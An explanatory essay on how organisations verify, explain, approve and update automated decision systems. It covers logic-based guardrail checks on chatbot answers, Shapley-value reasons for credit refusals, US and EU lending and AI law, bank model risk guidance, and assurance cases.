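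AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes how an organisation uploads its policy and the tool extracts logical rules and a list of variables for people to review and test. When a chatbot later answers a question, a language model translates the exchange into values for those variables, and the tool checks them against the rules.

For the lender, one rule would be

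(debt payments > 43) → declined

Suppose a customer says that debt payments take up 44% of their income, and the chatbot replies that they qualify for a loan. The translation is "debt payments = 44, declined = false". Those values necessarily contradict the rule, so the tool marks the answer as invalid.

The translation offers no such certainty. Suppose the customer meant 44% of income after tax, but the policy uses income before tax. The chatbot could be right that they qualify, and the tool would reject the answer because of a wrong value. The tool may also have translated the policy itself wrongly. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists common errors, including a missing "not" and a reversed implication. If the lender's rule came out as

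declined → (debt payments > 43)

then approving someone at 44% would not contradict it, and the bad answer would get through.

Measured error rates are high, though they come from harder conditions than those of a well-tested company policy. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found none in which errors in meaning occurred less than 10% of the time on open-ended tasks. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026), Hou, Erata and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to translate English into logic. Its first attempt was right 44% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts was right 55% of the time. Larger models should do better. These scores may also be too low, because Hou and colleagues compared each translation with a single reference answer, a method that *FOL-Proof* (2026) calls inherently inaccurate.

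An organisation can catch some of the errors. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends checking that each requirement has at least one formal rule, then searching the rules for contradictions and redundancy, much as ONCOCIN's checker did. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again, then test whether the two logical versions are equivalent. Equivalence is good evidence that the translation is faithful, but an ambiguity could cause the same error in both versions.

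Even a perfect translation covers only what the policy's variables describe. AWS gives the example of a student who says they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. The tool might mark this claim as valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. The tool also does not block anything itself, so the operator has to decide what to do with an invalid answer.

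### Whether the provable properties matter

A common objection is that the properties people can prove are seldom the ones they care about. Many of the competition problems involve checking whether an image classifier gives the same answer after small changes to the pixels. A hospital wants to know whether patients will survive at home, which no analysis of the model alone can prove because it depends on the patients.

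The sentence classifiers, some of which come from work on medical chatbots, take each sentence as a list of 30 numbers. For each sentence, researchers generated rewordings with the same meaning and drew the smallest box of numbers that contained them all. The property to be proved was that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The verifier refuted 662 of the 1,080 properties, but a counterexample is only a point in the box and may not correspond to any real sentence.

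The objection is right about outcomes, but it applies equally to rule bases, such as Michigan's fraud rules. It is less convincing about behaviour. In the competition, the problems about database and video-streaming predictions included monotonic properties, and the winner proved all 194. A lender can guarantee that higher income never counts against an applicant, and a bank can guarantee that a thief will not get past its fraud model by changing one easily altered detail. These guarantees still hold if the mix of applicants or thieves changes, while a measured failure rate may not.

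For the pneumonia tool, a monotonic constraint could guarantee that adding asthma to a record never lowers the predicted risk. This guarantee would replace the test on 2,995 records. The constraint would not show that the predicted risk for asthmatics is high enough, because a model that didn't use asthma as an input would also satisfy it. The hospital could add an outer rule that sends every patient with asthma to a doctor, whatever the score.

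## Giving reasons for a credit decision

A proof covers applicants in general, but someone refused a loan wants to know what counted against their own application. Lenders in the United States have to tell them, and many use *reason codes*, standard statements of the factors behind a decision, such as "delinquent credit obligations". How a lender arrives at those reasons depends on the kind of system it uses.

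### One declined applicant, three systems

Suppose an applicant has debt payments of 41% of income, a missed payment in the last year and a credit score of 600. The lender's program declines the application because one rule rejects anyone with both a missed payment in the last year and a score below 620. The program can record which rule applied, so the reasons are those two conditions, and the debt payments played no part. But the record depends on how someone wrote the program. If the debt payments were 45% of income, a second rule about debt payments would also apply, and a program that stops at the first match would record only one of the two rules.

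Every factor in a scorecard contributes to the score. Suppose a scorecard with a pass mark of 85 gives this applicant 50 points. The factor with the fewest points isn't necessarily the main reason for the rejection, because some factors carry more points than others. Lenders therefore compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, applicants who just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
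|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments | 25 | 29 | 4 | 26 | 1 |
| Missed payment | 10 | 28 | 18 | 34 | 24 |
| Credit score | 15 | 29 | 14 | 42 | 27 |

The applicant lost the most points on the missed payment when compared with applicants who just passed, but on the credit score when compared with all applicants. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the US rules on these notices, accepts both comparisons in its *Comment for 1002.9*. So even a scorecard that anyone can read can produce two different main reasons for the same person.

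Boosted trees have no table of points. Suppose the lender has trained such a model, and that for people with debt payments of 41% it estimates these probabilities of default:

| | Score 600 | Score 640 | Score 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 9% | 8% | 4% |
| Missed payment | 20% | 12% | 7% |

The applicant's probability of default is 20%, and the lender declines anyone above 10%. To find reasons, the lender can pick an approved applicant as a reference and divide the difference between the two probabilities among the inputs. This is called *attribution*.

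### The Shapley value

The most common way to divide the difference comes from game theory. Start with the reference applicant and switch the inputs to the declined applicant's values one at a time, noting how much the output changes at each step. The change from one input can depend on which others have already switched, so the *Shapley value* of an input is its average change over all possible orders. For input j out of n inputs, it is

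φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs that leaves out j, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the sum runs over all such sets. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the declined applicant's values and the rest have the reference's.

Suppose the reference has the same debt payments, no missed payment and a score of 700. Only two inputs differ, so they can be changed in two orders.

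| Order of switching | Change from missed payment | Change from credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 4% to 7%, or 3 points | 7% to 20%, or 13 points |
| Credit score first | 9% to 20%, or 11 points | 4% to 9%, or 5 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 7 points | 9 points |

The two values add up to 16 points, which is exactly the gap between 4% and 20%. The credit score is the leading reason. (In practice lenders usually divide log-odds instead of probabilities, but the method is the same.)

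Now keep the model and the declined applicant fixed, and change only the reference.

| Approved reference applicant | Reference's probability | Missed payment | Credit score | Leading reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, score 700 | 4% | 7 | 9 | Credit score |
| No missed payment, score 640 | 8% | 7.5 | 4.5 | Missed payment |
| Missed payment, score 700 | 7% | 0 | 13 | Credit score |

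All three attributions are arithmetically correct. The last one gives the missed payment no weight because the reference applicant had also missed a payment.

### How often the reference matters

Sudjianto and Burakov's *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* measures this effect in simulated credit files. They trained boosted trees and set a cutoff that declined the riskiest 20% of applicants. In each of five runs, they compared each of 400 declined applicants with 50 who had only just passed, chosen either at random or by similarity to the declined applicant, as measured by the model's own trees.

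Switching from random to similar references changed the leading reason for 32% of the declined applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated the data, so they knew the true risk formula. With the same references, that formula gave the same leading reason as the trained model for 93.2% of applicants.

In the most extreme case, the applicant had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a credit limit of about $31,000. The random references were also using 53% of their credit on average, so late payments accounted for the whole gap in log-odds between them and the applicant. The similar references had all paid late at some point but were using only 27%. Compared with them, credit use accounted for 1.14 of the 1.75 gap in log-odds, and late payments for 0.61.

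The same applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, which counted against the applicant by 0.40 when compared with the random references. By design, the simulation gave newer files a lower risk when credit use was high, so the attribution described the model correctly. But an applicant who read "length of credit history" in a letter would probably conclude that the history was too short.

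### What US law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out how lenders must comply with it. When a lender declines a consumer's application, it has to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The CFPB's official commentary adds several conditions:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one.
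- No fixed number applies, but more than four reasons are unlikely to help.
- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".
- A lender must disclose a factor even if its connection with repaying loans is unclear. The commentary's example is "age of automobile".

A lender can't just tick the closest reason on a standard form. According to the appendix to Regulation B, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a lender that accepts only bank references has to write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

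These conditions also apply when a lender puts rules around its model. The applicant whose debt payments were 44% of income and whose score was 760 was declined solely because of the veto. The lender must name the debt payments, because the commentary requires it to disclose any factor that leads to automatic denial. If a loan officer declines someone whom the software has passed, the lender must draw its reasons from what the officer reviewed.

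The choice of reference may matter little for the applicant with a score of 600, since a letter could list both reasons. It matters more in a model with dozens of inputs, where it can push a factor out of the top four and therefore out of the letter.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In 2022 the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* made clear that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to credit decisions that use complex algorithms. Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the sample forms. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*.

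A larger change followed in April 2026, when the CFPB published a rule that removes disparate-impact liability from Regulation B. A policy has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but harms a protected group more than others, and the lender either has no business need for it or could meet that need in a less harmful way. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026 (GAO, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, 2026). Under the new text, the Act covers only intentional discrimination, including the deliberate use of a neutral-looking factor as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic.

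The duty to give reasons remains. The CFPB's summary of the amended regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists notification of adverse action among its topics. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the amendments, also lists adverse action notices among the parts left unchanged. It adds that people can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and over other loans under some state laws.

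The rule may not survive legal challenge. NCLC describes a lawsuit against it in Washington, D.C., and two more organisations sued in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the Act.

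Letters to applicants are a poor substitute for the lost protection, because each letter explains the decision on one applicant, and detecting disparate impact requires comparing groups.

### The European rulings

In the European Union, the duty to give reasons comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. It also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice settled much of what this means for credit.

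SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders, argued that it only calculated scores and that the lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, the applicant might have had no right to an explanation from either company, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA hadn't refused the loan.

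Dun & Bradstreet Austria concerned a customer who was refused a 10-euro-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the court ruled that such a person has a right to know the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, but it may be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

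An American lender need only name a factor, whereas a European company has to explain how it used the data. The kind of explanation the court suggested avoids the problem of choosing a reference. In the boosted-tree example, the declined applicant would have had a 9% probability without the missed payment, and the lender would have approved the loan. A score of 700 would also have been enough, but a score of 640 would not. None of these statements involves another applicant. But someone still has to choose which changes to report, and with dozens of inputs there may be thousands of combinations that would have led to approval.

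### Do the reasons stay the same?

A lender that retrains its model wants the reasons it gives to stay much the same if nothing important has changed. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) tested whether they do by training 100 boosted-tree models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts. The models differed only in their random seeds, and their AUROCs all lay between 0.774 and 0.781. Lin and Wang ranked 79 inputs for each model with SHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values.

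The top of the ranking was stable across the 100 models, with the credit limit first in 96 and second in the other four. Inputs in the middle were not stable. For example, the input that recorded whether the customer was carrying a balance in August 2005 took 25 different ranks between 15th and 61st. Overall agreement was 0.9775, where 1 means identical rankings.

Some of the agreement behind that figure comes from inputs that hardly ever matter, such as an eight-month payment delay, which ranked last in all 100 models. Lin and Wang also ranked inputs by their total effect across all accounts. An individual applicant's main reason could be an input that ranks 30th overall, and the study doesn't show how stable those individual reasons are.

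The reasons given for a decision can change even without retraining the model. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times on the same model and the same applicant. Exact Shapley values need the model's output for every combination of switched inputs, or 64 combinations for six inputs and more than a million for 20. SHAP usually samples these combinations instead. It also replaces the single reference applicant with a sample of people, 100 in this study, and a different sample can give a different answer.

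For a neural network on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the leading reason differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. A better sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. On a smaller German dataset, the usual leading reason ranked first about 96% to 97% of the time. Even there, Hwang and colleagues found a declined applicant whose top three reasons in one run were all different from the top three in another, although the model was highly confident about the decision.

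Lenders can make the reruns agree by replacing the random sample with a few typical profiles, but the reasons then tend to differ from those the full data would give. With a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three reasons differed substantially from the full-data reasons in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with random sampling. Fixing the random seed also makes the reruns agree, but it does not make the letter more accurate.

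### Testing whether a reason is faithful

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model behaved. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) puts eight of the many proposed tests for faithfulness into a common mathematical form and proves that some can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The paper includes no experiment, so it doesn't show how often this happens in lending.

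One test, *comprehensiveness*, measures how much the score changes if the named factors are no longer adverse. Another, *sufficiency*, measures how much of the score remains if only the named factors are adverse. The two can conflict, as shown by an example that Shanklin and colleagues use for another purpose. A short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but either one alone adds nothing. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

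| Factor named in the letter | Fall if only this factor improves | Amount left if only this factor is adverse | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High credit use | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Short credit history | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the letter has room for one reason, it would name high credit use if the lender ranks reasons by comprehensiveness, and late payments if it ranks them by sufficiency. The Shapley value splits the joint effect in half, so a letter with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries, even though reducing credit use would help this applicant more than fixing either of those. If the credit bureau had recorded the credit use wrongly, nothing in the letter would prompt the applicant to check it.

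Judging each factor by the fall alone would not work either. Suppose a model adds a penalty if an applicant has a short credit history or high credit use, and this applicant has both. Improving only one leaves the penalty in place, so each factor would appear to contribute nothing.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the letter must determine how its reasons are calculated. US lawmakers wanted these letters to discourage discrimination and to help people correct errors or improve their applications. This purpose favours using someone who only just passed as the reference, because the applicant needs to know where they fell short of approval. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that allows such a reference, but they illustrated it with a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. Shanklin and colleagues find good arguments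 on both sides about how to divide joint effects and leave the question open.

### Readable models or later explanations

Some researchers conclude that lenders should use models people can read instead of trying to explain complex ones. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for readable models, because a separate explanation can misdescribe a complex model and the loss of accuracy from using a readable one is often small or zero. Others argue that a more accurate model approves more people who will repay, and that a lender can explain its decisions well enough afterwards.

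Combined models gained 3 to 5 points of AUROC in the 2015 comparison, an improvement in accuracy that a large lender would certainly notice.

But some models that people can read are more accurate than a traditional scorecard. In the hospital data, additive models with pairwise interaction terms did about as well as boosted trees, though that result may not carry over to loans. To find out, a lender should train both kinds of model on its own data before deciding that it needs boosted trees.

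The case for complex models is stronger when the effect of one factor depends strongly on another. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the traditional scorecard value for the age of a credit file pointed in the right direction for only 28% of the applicants for whom it made a material difference. But they had built that reversal into the data, and an additive model with a single term combining file age and credit use could in principle represent it too.

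Reading the model directly avoids several of the problems with explanations. Each factor in a scorecard has its own points, so there are no joint effects to divide and no need for sampling, and an auditor can recalculate the reasons by hand. Someone still has to choose the reference, as the scorecard example showed. If the model includes terms for pairs of factors, someone also has to decide how to divide each term between the two factors.

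A readable model is the better choice for giving reasons if it is about as accurate. A lender that keeps boosted trees can still avoid much of the instability. Sudjianto and Burakov sorted the inputs into six groups, such as late payments and credit use, and calculated exact Shapley values for the groups. With 50 references, that takes at most 3,200 model outputs per applicant. The lender should also settle its policy on references before it declines anyone, so that it can't pick the most convenient reason afterwards. Monotonic constraints also help, since they can prevent a long credit history from counting against anyone.

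### What the rule trace told the applicant

Under the rule in the first example, the lender refuses anyone with a missed payment and a score below 620, whatever else is in their file. An attribution doesn't guarantee that the same reason would lead to refusal for everyone. It can identify a missed payment as the main reason for one person's refusal even though the lender approves someone else with a missed payment and a score of 700.

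The trace also shows what would reverse the decision. If the applicant proves that the payment arrived on time, or that the score should have been 620, the rule no longer applies and the lender has to approve the loan. A Shapley value of 7.5 points for the missed payment doesn't show whether correcting that one fact would reverse the decision, so the lender would have to run the model again to find out.

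An applicant needs only the policy and two facts from their own file to check the trace. To check an attribution, they would need the model, the reference applicants and the lender's method of choosing them, and a US lender doesn't have to include any of these in its letter.

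## Approving a system before use

The manager can read the lender's written policy in a minute and, by signing it, approve everything the program will do, as long as the program matches the text. Nobody can approve 300 boosted trees this way, because a reviewer could print all 2,400 end points and still not know what the model would do with most applicants. The reviewer has to judge evidence about the model instead, such as where its data came from and how it performed in tests.

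Being able to read the rules does not guarantee a good decision, because whoever reviews a system also needs the power to stop it. In Michigan, an agency attorney understood the fraud rules well enough to recommend against them, but the agency used them anyway.

### How banks review a model

From 2011 until April 2026, US banks followed *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. These people need the right incentives, competence and influence. The Michigan attorney seems to have had the incentives and competence but not the influence.

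If the lender were a bank using a boosted-tree model, it would begin its review with an inventory of all its models. Each entry would record the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, who developed and validated it, and when the next validation is due. It would also list inputs that come from other models, such as the credit score.

Next, someone who did not build the model and has no stake in the result assesses its *conceptual soundness*, meaning whether the data, inputs and method suit the purpose. The reviewer can check whether each weight in a logistic regression has a sensible sign, but for boosted trees has to change inputs, separately and together, and look for unexpected jumps in the output.

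*Outcomes analysis* compares predictions with what happened. Suppose the lender approves 1,000 applicants, each with a predicted default probability of 4%. It should expect 40 defaults, and if borrowers default independently, the number will fall between 28 and 52 about 95% of the time. If 65 default, the lender has to find out why. The model may be wrong, or a recession may have hit many borrowers at once, in which case the range was too narrow. Defaults can take years to appear, so banks also track early signs of trouble.

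*Ongoing monitoring* starts when the model goes into use. Among other things, the bank records how often staff override the model. If they override it often, or if their decisions turn out better than the model's, the model probably needs rebuilding.

A bank that found serious deficiencies in a model was supposed to keep it out of use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies were fixed.

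### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The new guidance keeps effective challenge and the same three parts of validation but loosens much of the rest.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it is meant for | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
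| Force | Supervisors expected banks to conform | No enforceable standards, and no supervisory criticism for non-compliance |
| Conceptual soundness | Published research and industry practice should support the method | Interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical than theory for some models |
| Independence | Validators generally have no role in developing or using the model | The rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
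| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Use before validation | Possible if, for example, data are lacking, with other controls | Also possible for an urgent business need, with other controls |

The change in the last row is smaller than it looks, because the old guidance also allowed some models to be used early. The row on conceptual soundness matters more for learned models. No economic theory predicts what the 2,400 end points should be, so a reviewer who required such a theory would have to reject every boosted-tree model.

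The substitutes also have weaknesses. Interpretability measures can depend on arbitrary choices, as the reasons for credit decisions did. Benchmarking compares one model with another, and two models trained on the same bad label will tend to agree. A hospital that checked one model of medical costs against another would not have learned how ill its patients were. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that a close match could give a bank "a false degree of comfort".

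The agencies attribute the changes to 15 years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. According to Davis Polk's *Visual memo key changes under federal banking agencies revised model risk*, many saw the old guidance as too prescriptive, and examiners had long treated it as law. The new guidance gives no figures on how many faulty models the old reviews caught, so it is hard to judge what banks will lose if they review models less.

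### Systems outside the guidance

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex method, based on statistical, economic or financial theory, for turning data into numerical estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based processes with no such theory behind them. It therefore excludes the lender's policy if somebody simply chose 43%, but the policy's status is less clear if an analyst derived that figure from default statistics. Boosted trees and fraud-detection networks are still covered.

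The guidance also excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. Oddly, it therefore covers a model trained to replace the lender's one-sentence policy, but not the policy itself when a program runs it or a language model reads it in a prompt.

Hand-coded rules never clearly met the 2011 guidance's definition of a model, which required a quantitative estimate, because a rule may output only a decision such as "decline." But that guidance also called for a "rigorous control process" for more qualitative approaches outside the definition. The new guidance leaves the controls for anything outside its scope to each bank's own risk management. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) advises banks to reassess their model inventories, since simple rule-based systems and spreadsheets may no longer need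 full model risk management. A system without a statistical model can still need an independent review, as Michigan's fraud system did.

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans to ask for information on how banks use it. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. SR 11-7 gave each model a named owner and an independent validator. When several agents work in sequence, one agent's error becomes the next one's input, and it may be unclear who is responsible for the result.

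Another article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, defends the exclusion on the grounds that the technology changes too fast for a fixed framework. The exclusion doesn't mean that banks can ignore the risk, and supervisors can still act against unsafe or unsound practices. The speed of change is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests, but a weaker reason to leave out effective challenge, which doesn't depend on the technology.

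Supervisors have since begun to fill the gap. In a later framework, the OCC (2026) explains to examiners how to evaluate banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions and fraud detection. The framework has sections on testing, vendors and independent challenge. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published their own questions and risk tiers for examiners in September.

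### Assurance cases

A reviewer can have many test results and still not know whether they justify using the system. An *assurance case* addresses this by setting out a claim, the evidence for it and the argument that connects them. An assurance case for a safety claim is called a safety case, and some developers now also write them for frontier AI models.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe a method from the University of York for building such a case around a learned model. It has six stages:

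1. Scope. The developers work out how a wrong output could contribute to harm, and which safety requirements the model must therefore meet.
2. Requirements. They translate these into things they can measure, such as a maximum error rate, and have experts check that the translation preserves the meaning.
3. Data. They specify what the data must cover and how accurate the labels must be, then check the data against this.
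4. Training. They record and justify their choices.
5. Verification. They test the model on data kept apart from development.
6. Deployment. They install the model in the real system and test it there.

Each stage produces evidence and a piece of the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for part of a car's automatic emergency brake and reports a total of 34 documents and other items of evidence.

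The translation in the second stage is difficult because people cannot easily write down everything they mean by "safe". Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between the intention and the written requirement a "semantic gap". Labels can also be a problem. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three retinal specialists labelled images first by majority vote and then by discussing them until they agreed. The same model made 30% fewer errors when judged against the second set of labels.

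A short case for the pneumonia tool could start from the claim that adults it rates low-risk can safely go home from this emergency department. Most of the evidence comes from the earlier test plan.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The written requirements capture what doctors mean by "safe" | Emergency doctors who did not build the tool review them | The doctors know which patients do well only because of hospital care |
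| The recorded outcomes are accurate | Two doctors find no errors in 299 records | The records are a random sample |
| Fewer than 1% of low-risk patients would die at home | At most 4 of 1,000 low-risk patients die while doctors cannot see the scores | **Weakest link:** the hospital assumes that patients who do well under its care would also do well at home |
| Asthma never lowers the predicted risk | The model has a monotonic constraint | The constraint covers every possible patient |
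| The installed tool works as it did in testing | Staff run old cases through the department's own software | The cases include missing and mistyped values |

The main claim could be false even if all the evidence is sound. Asthma is the known example of a condition that looks safe because of hospital care, but there may be others.

AMLAS would not necessarily expose the problem. It records the correctness of the whole system's safety requirements as an assumption, which a separate safety case has to justify. If the hospital had asked only that fewer than 1% of low-risk patients die under its care, the model could meet that requirement despite the problem. A reviewer can at least use the table to find what to object to.

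Direct evidence has to come from patients who go home. The reviewer could first approve the tool only for a trial in which these patients have daily check-ups, then approve ordinary use if the trial succeeds.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act makes many of these practices a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, though not those that detect fraud, and medical devices that use AI and need an outside assessment under device law. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must:

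- manage risks throughout the system's life;
- use relevant and representative data, and check it for bias;
- keep technical documentation and build in automatic logs;
- give users instructions that state the system's accuracy and limitations;
- design the system so that people can oversee it;
- achieve a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and security.

The provider of a credit-scoring system checks its own compliance before putting the system on the market. For medical devices, an independent body normally checks compliance as part of device approval. Later changes to a device raise further questions.

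None of these duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for medical devices. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates will apply even if the standards are late again, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

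The pneumonia tool could fall into both categories, because the Act also lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses. Its developer would be wise to plan for the earlier date. The duties for medical devices may also shrink, because the European Commission can limit them where device law already gives equal protection.

Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit model for years without meeting the new requirements.

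The Act generally does not cover rules written solely by people. But the amended law's list of AI types for assessment bodies includes expert systems, so the Act may cover some rule bases.

### When the vendor withholds the model

Many lenders and hospitals buy their models, and the vendor may keep the code, data and method secret. Under SR 11-7, banks were expected to require evidence of how the vendor had developed the model, appropriate test results and a clear statement of the model's limitations. They also needed a plan in case the vendor stopped supplying it. SR 26-2 is less detailed, but under it a bank should still validate the model, or have someone else do so, and check its results in use.

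A lender can learn a good deal about a model without inspecting its internals. The lender can run its own past loans through the model and compare the predictions with the actual outcomes. It can add a missed payment to each application and check that the estimated risk does not fall. It can also train a simple logistic regression on the same loans and investigate the applicants on whom the two models disagree most.

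The past loans have to date from after the vendor finished training. Otherwise some may have been in the training data, perhaps through a credit bureau, and the model would look better than it is. The lender can't work out when training finished, so it should get the date from the vendor in writing. It also can't run a verifier on a model it doesn't have, so it has to rely on tests.

European law will help some buyers more than others. A bank that buys a finished credit-scoring system will be entitled to the instructions, but not to the code or the training data. If the bank instead builds a purchased component into its own system, it becomes the provider, and the supplier must agree in writing to give it the information and technical access it needs. The 2026 amendments added fines for suppliers that fail to do so.

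Any hospital that bought the first Epic sepsis model could have tested it in the background on its own patients before showing doctors any alerts. This test requires only the model's scores and the hospital's records, but the hospital has to define sepsis itself instead of adopting the vendor's billing codes.

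## Changing the system after release

An approval covers the version that the reviewer examined. Eventually somebody will want to change that version because the law changes, new data arrive or users find a fault. Some rule bases changed often (about half of XCON's rules changed every year), but each edit left a readable record of what had changed.

### A rule edit and a retraining

Suppose the lender raises its debt limit from 43% to 45%. The difference between the two versions is one line:

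```
- decline if debt payments > 43% of income
+ decline if debt payments > 45% of income
```

Applicants between the old and new limits go from a decline to an approval, unless the other rule also declines them. The lender can find and count the affected applicants in last year's files before anyone signs off on the change.

The tester then tries values close to both limits. Applicants at 43.1% and 45.0% should now get the loan, and one at 45.1% should not. An applicant at 44% with a missed payment and a score of 600 should still be declined. The tester also reruns the four original tests, and one fails because it expects a decline at exactly 45%. The program is right and the test is out of date, so the tester changes the test's value from 45% to 46%. If the lender regrets the edit, it restores the old line.

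Retraining the logistic regression works differently. When training has minimised the log loss, the model satisfies one equation for each of its four numbers:

Σ (p − y) × x = 0

Here p and y are each loan's predicted probability and actual outcome, as in the log loss, and x is one of the inputs (or 1, for the constant). For the missed-payment input, the predicted defaults among borrowers with a missed payment must therefore add up to the actual number. Every p depends on all four numbers, so the equations must be solved together. If the lender adds data on 500 recent loans made to people who had missed a payment, all four numbers can change.

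Suppose they become 1.17, 0.052, 1.0 and −0.0101, where they used to be 1.2, 0.05, 0.9 and −0.01. The threshold stays at 10%.

| Debt payments, % of income | Missed payment | Credit score | Old probability | New probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | yes | 640 | 9.5% | 10.3% | approve → decline |
| 42 | yes | 625 | 11.4% | 12.4% | decline |
| 44 | no | 760 | 1.5% | 1.5% | approve |
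| 30 | no | 489 | 10.1% | 9.9% | decline → approve |

The last applicant has no missed payment, but gets a loan because of new data about people who do.

Boosted trees are even more sensitive. If new data move one early split, every later tree has different errors to fit. Removing an input or altering a training setting can have the same effect. Machine learning engineers call this "changing anything changes everything". A line-by-line comparison of the old and new trees might show a change at nearly every end point, so the reviewer has to compare the two models' decisions instead.

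### Counting what an update breaks

Suppose the lender runs both versions on 10,000 past cases with known outcomes. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,700 | 300 | 9,000 |
| Old version wrong | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The net gain is 200 cases, but the update fixed 500 errors and made 300 new ones. Each of those 300 is a *negative flip*, a case that the old version decided correctly and the new one gets wrong. The usual measure is

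negative flip rate = (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all cases)

which is 3% here. Nobody could have worked this out from the two accuracy figures, which are compatible with anything from 0 to 800 negative flips.

The table also shows whether the improvement is real. If the two versions were equally good, the 800 changed cases should split about evenly, and a split of 500 fixes to 300 new errors would almost never happen by chance. With only 200 test cases, the same proportions would give 10 fixes and 6 new errors. A split at least that uneven happens by chance about 45% of the time.

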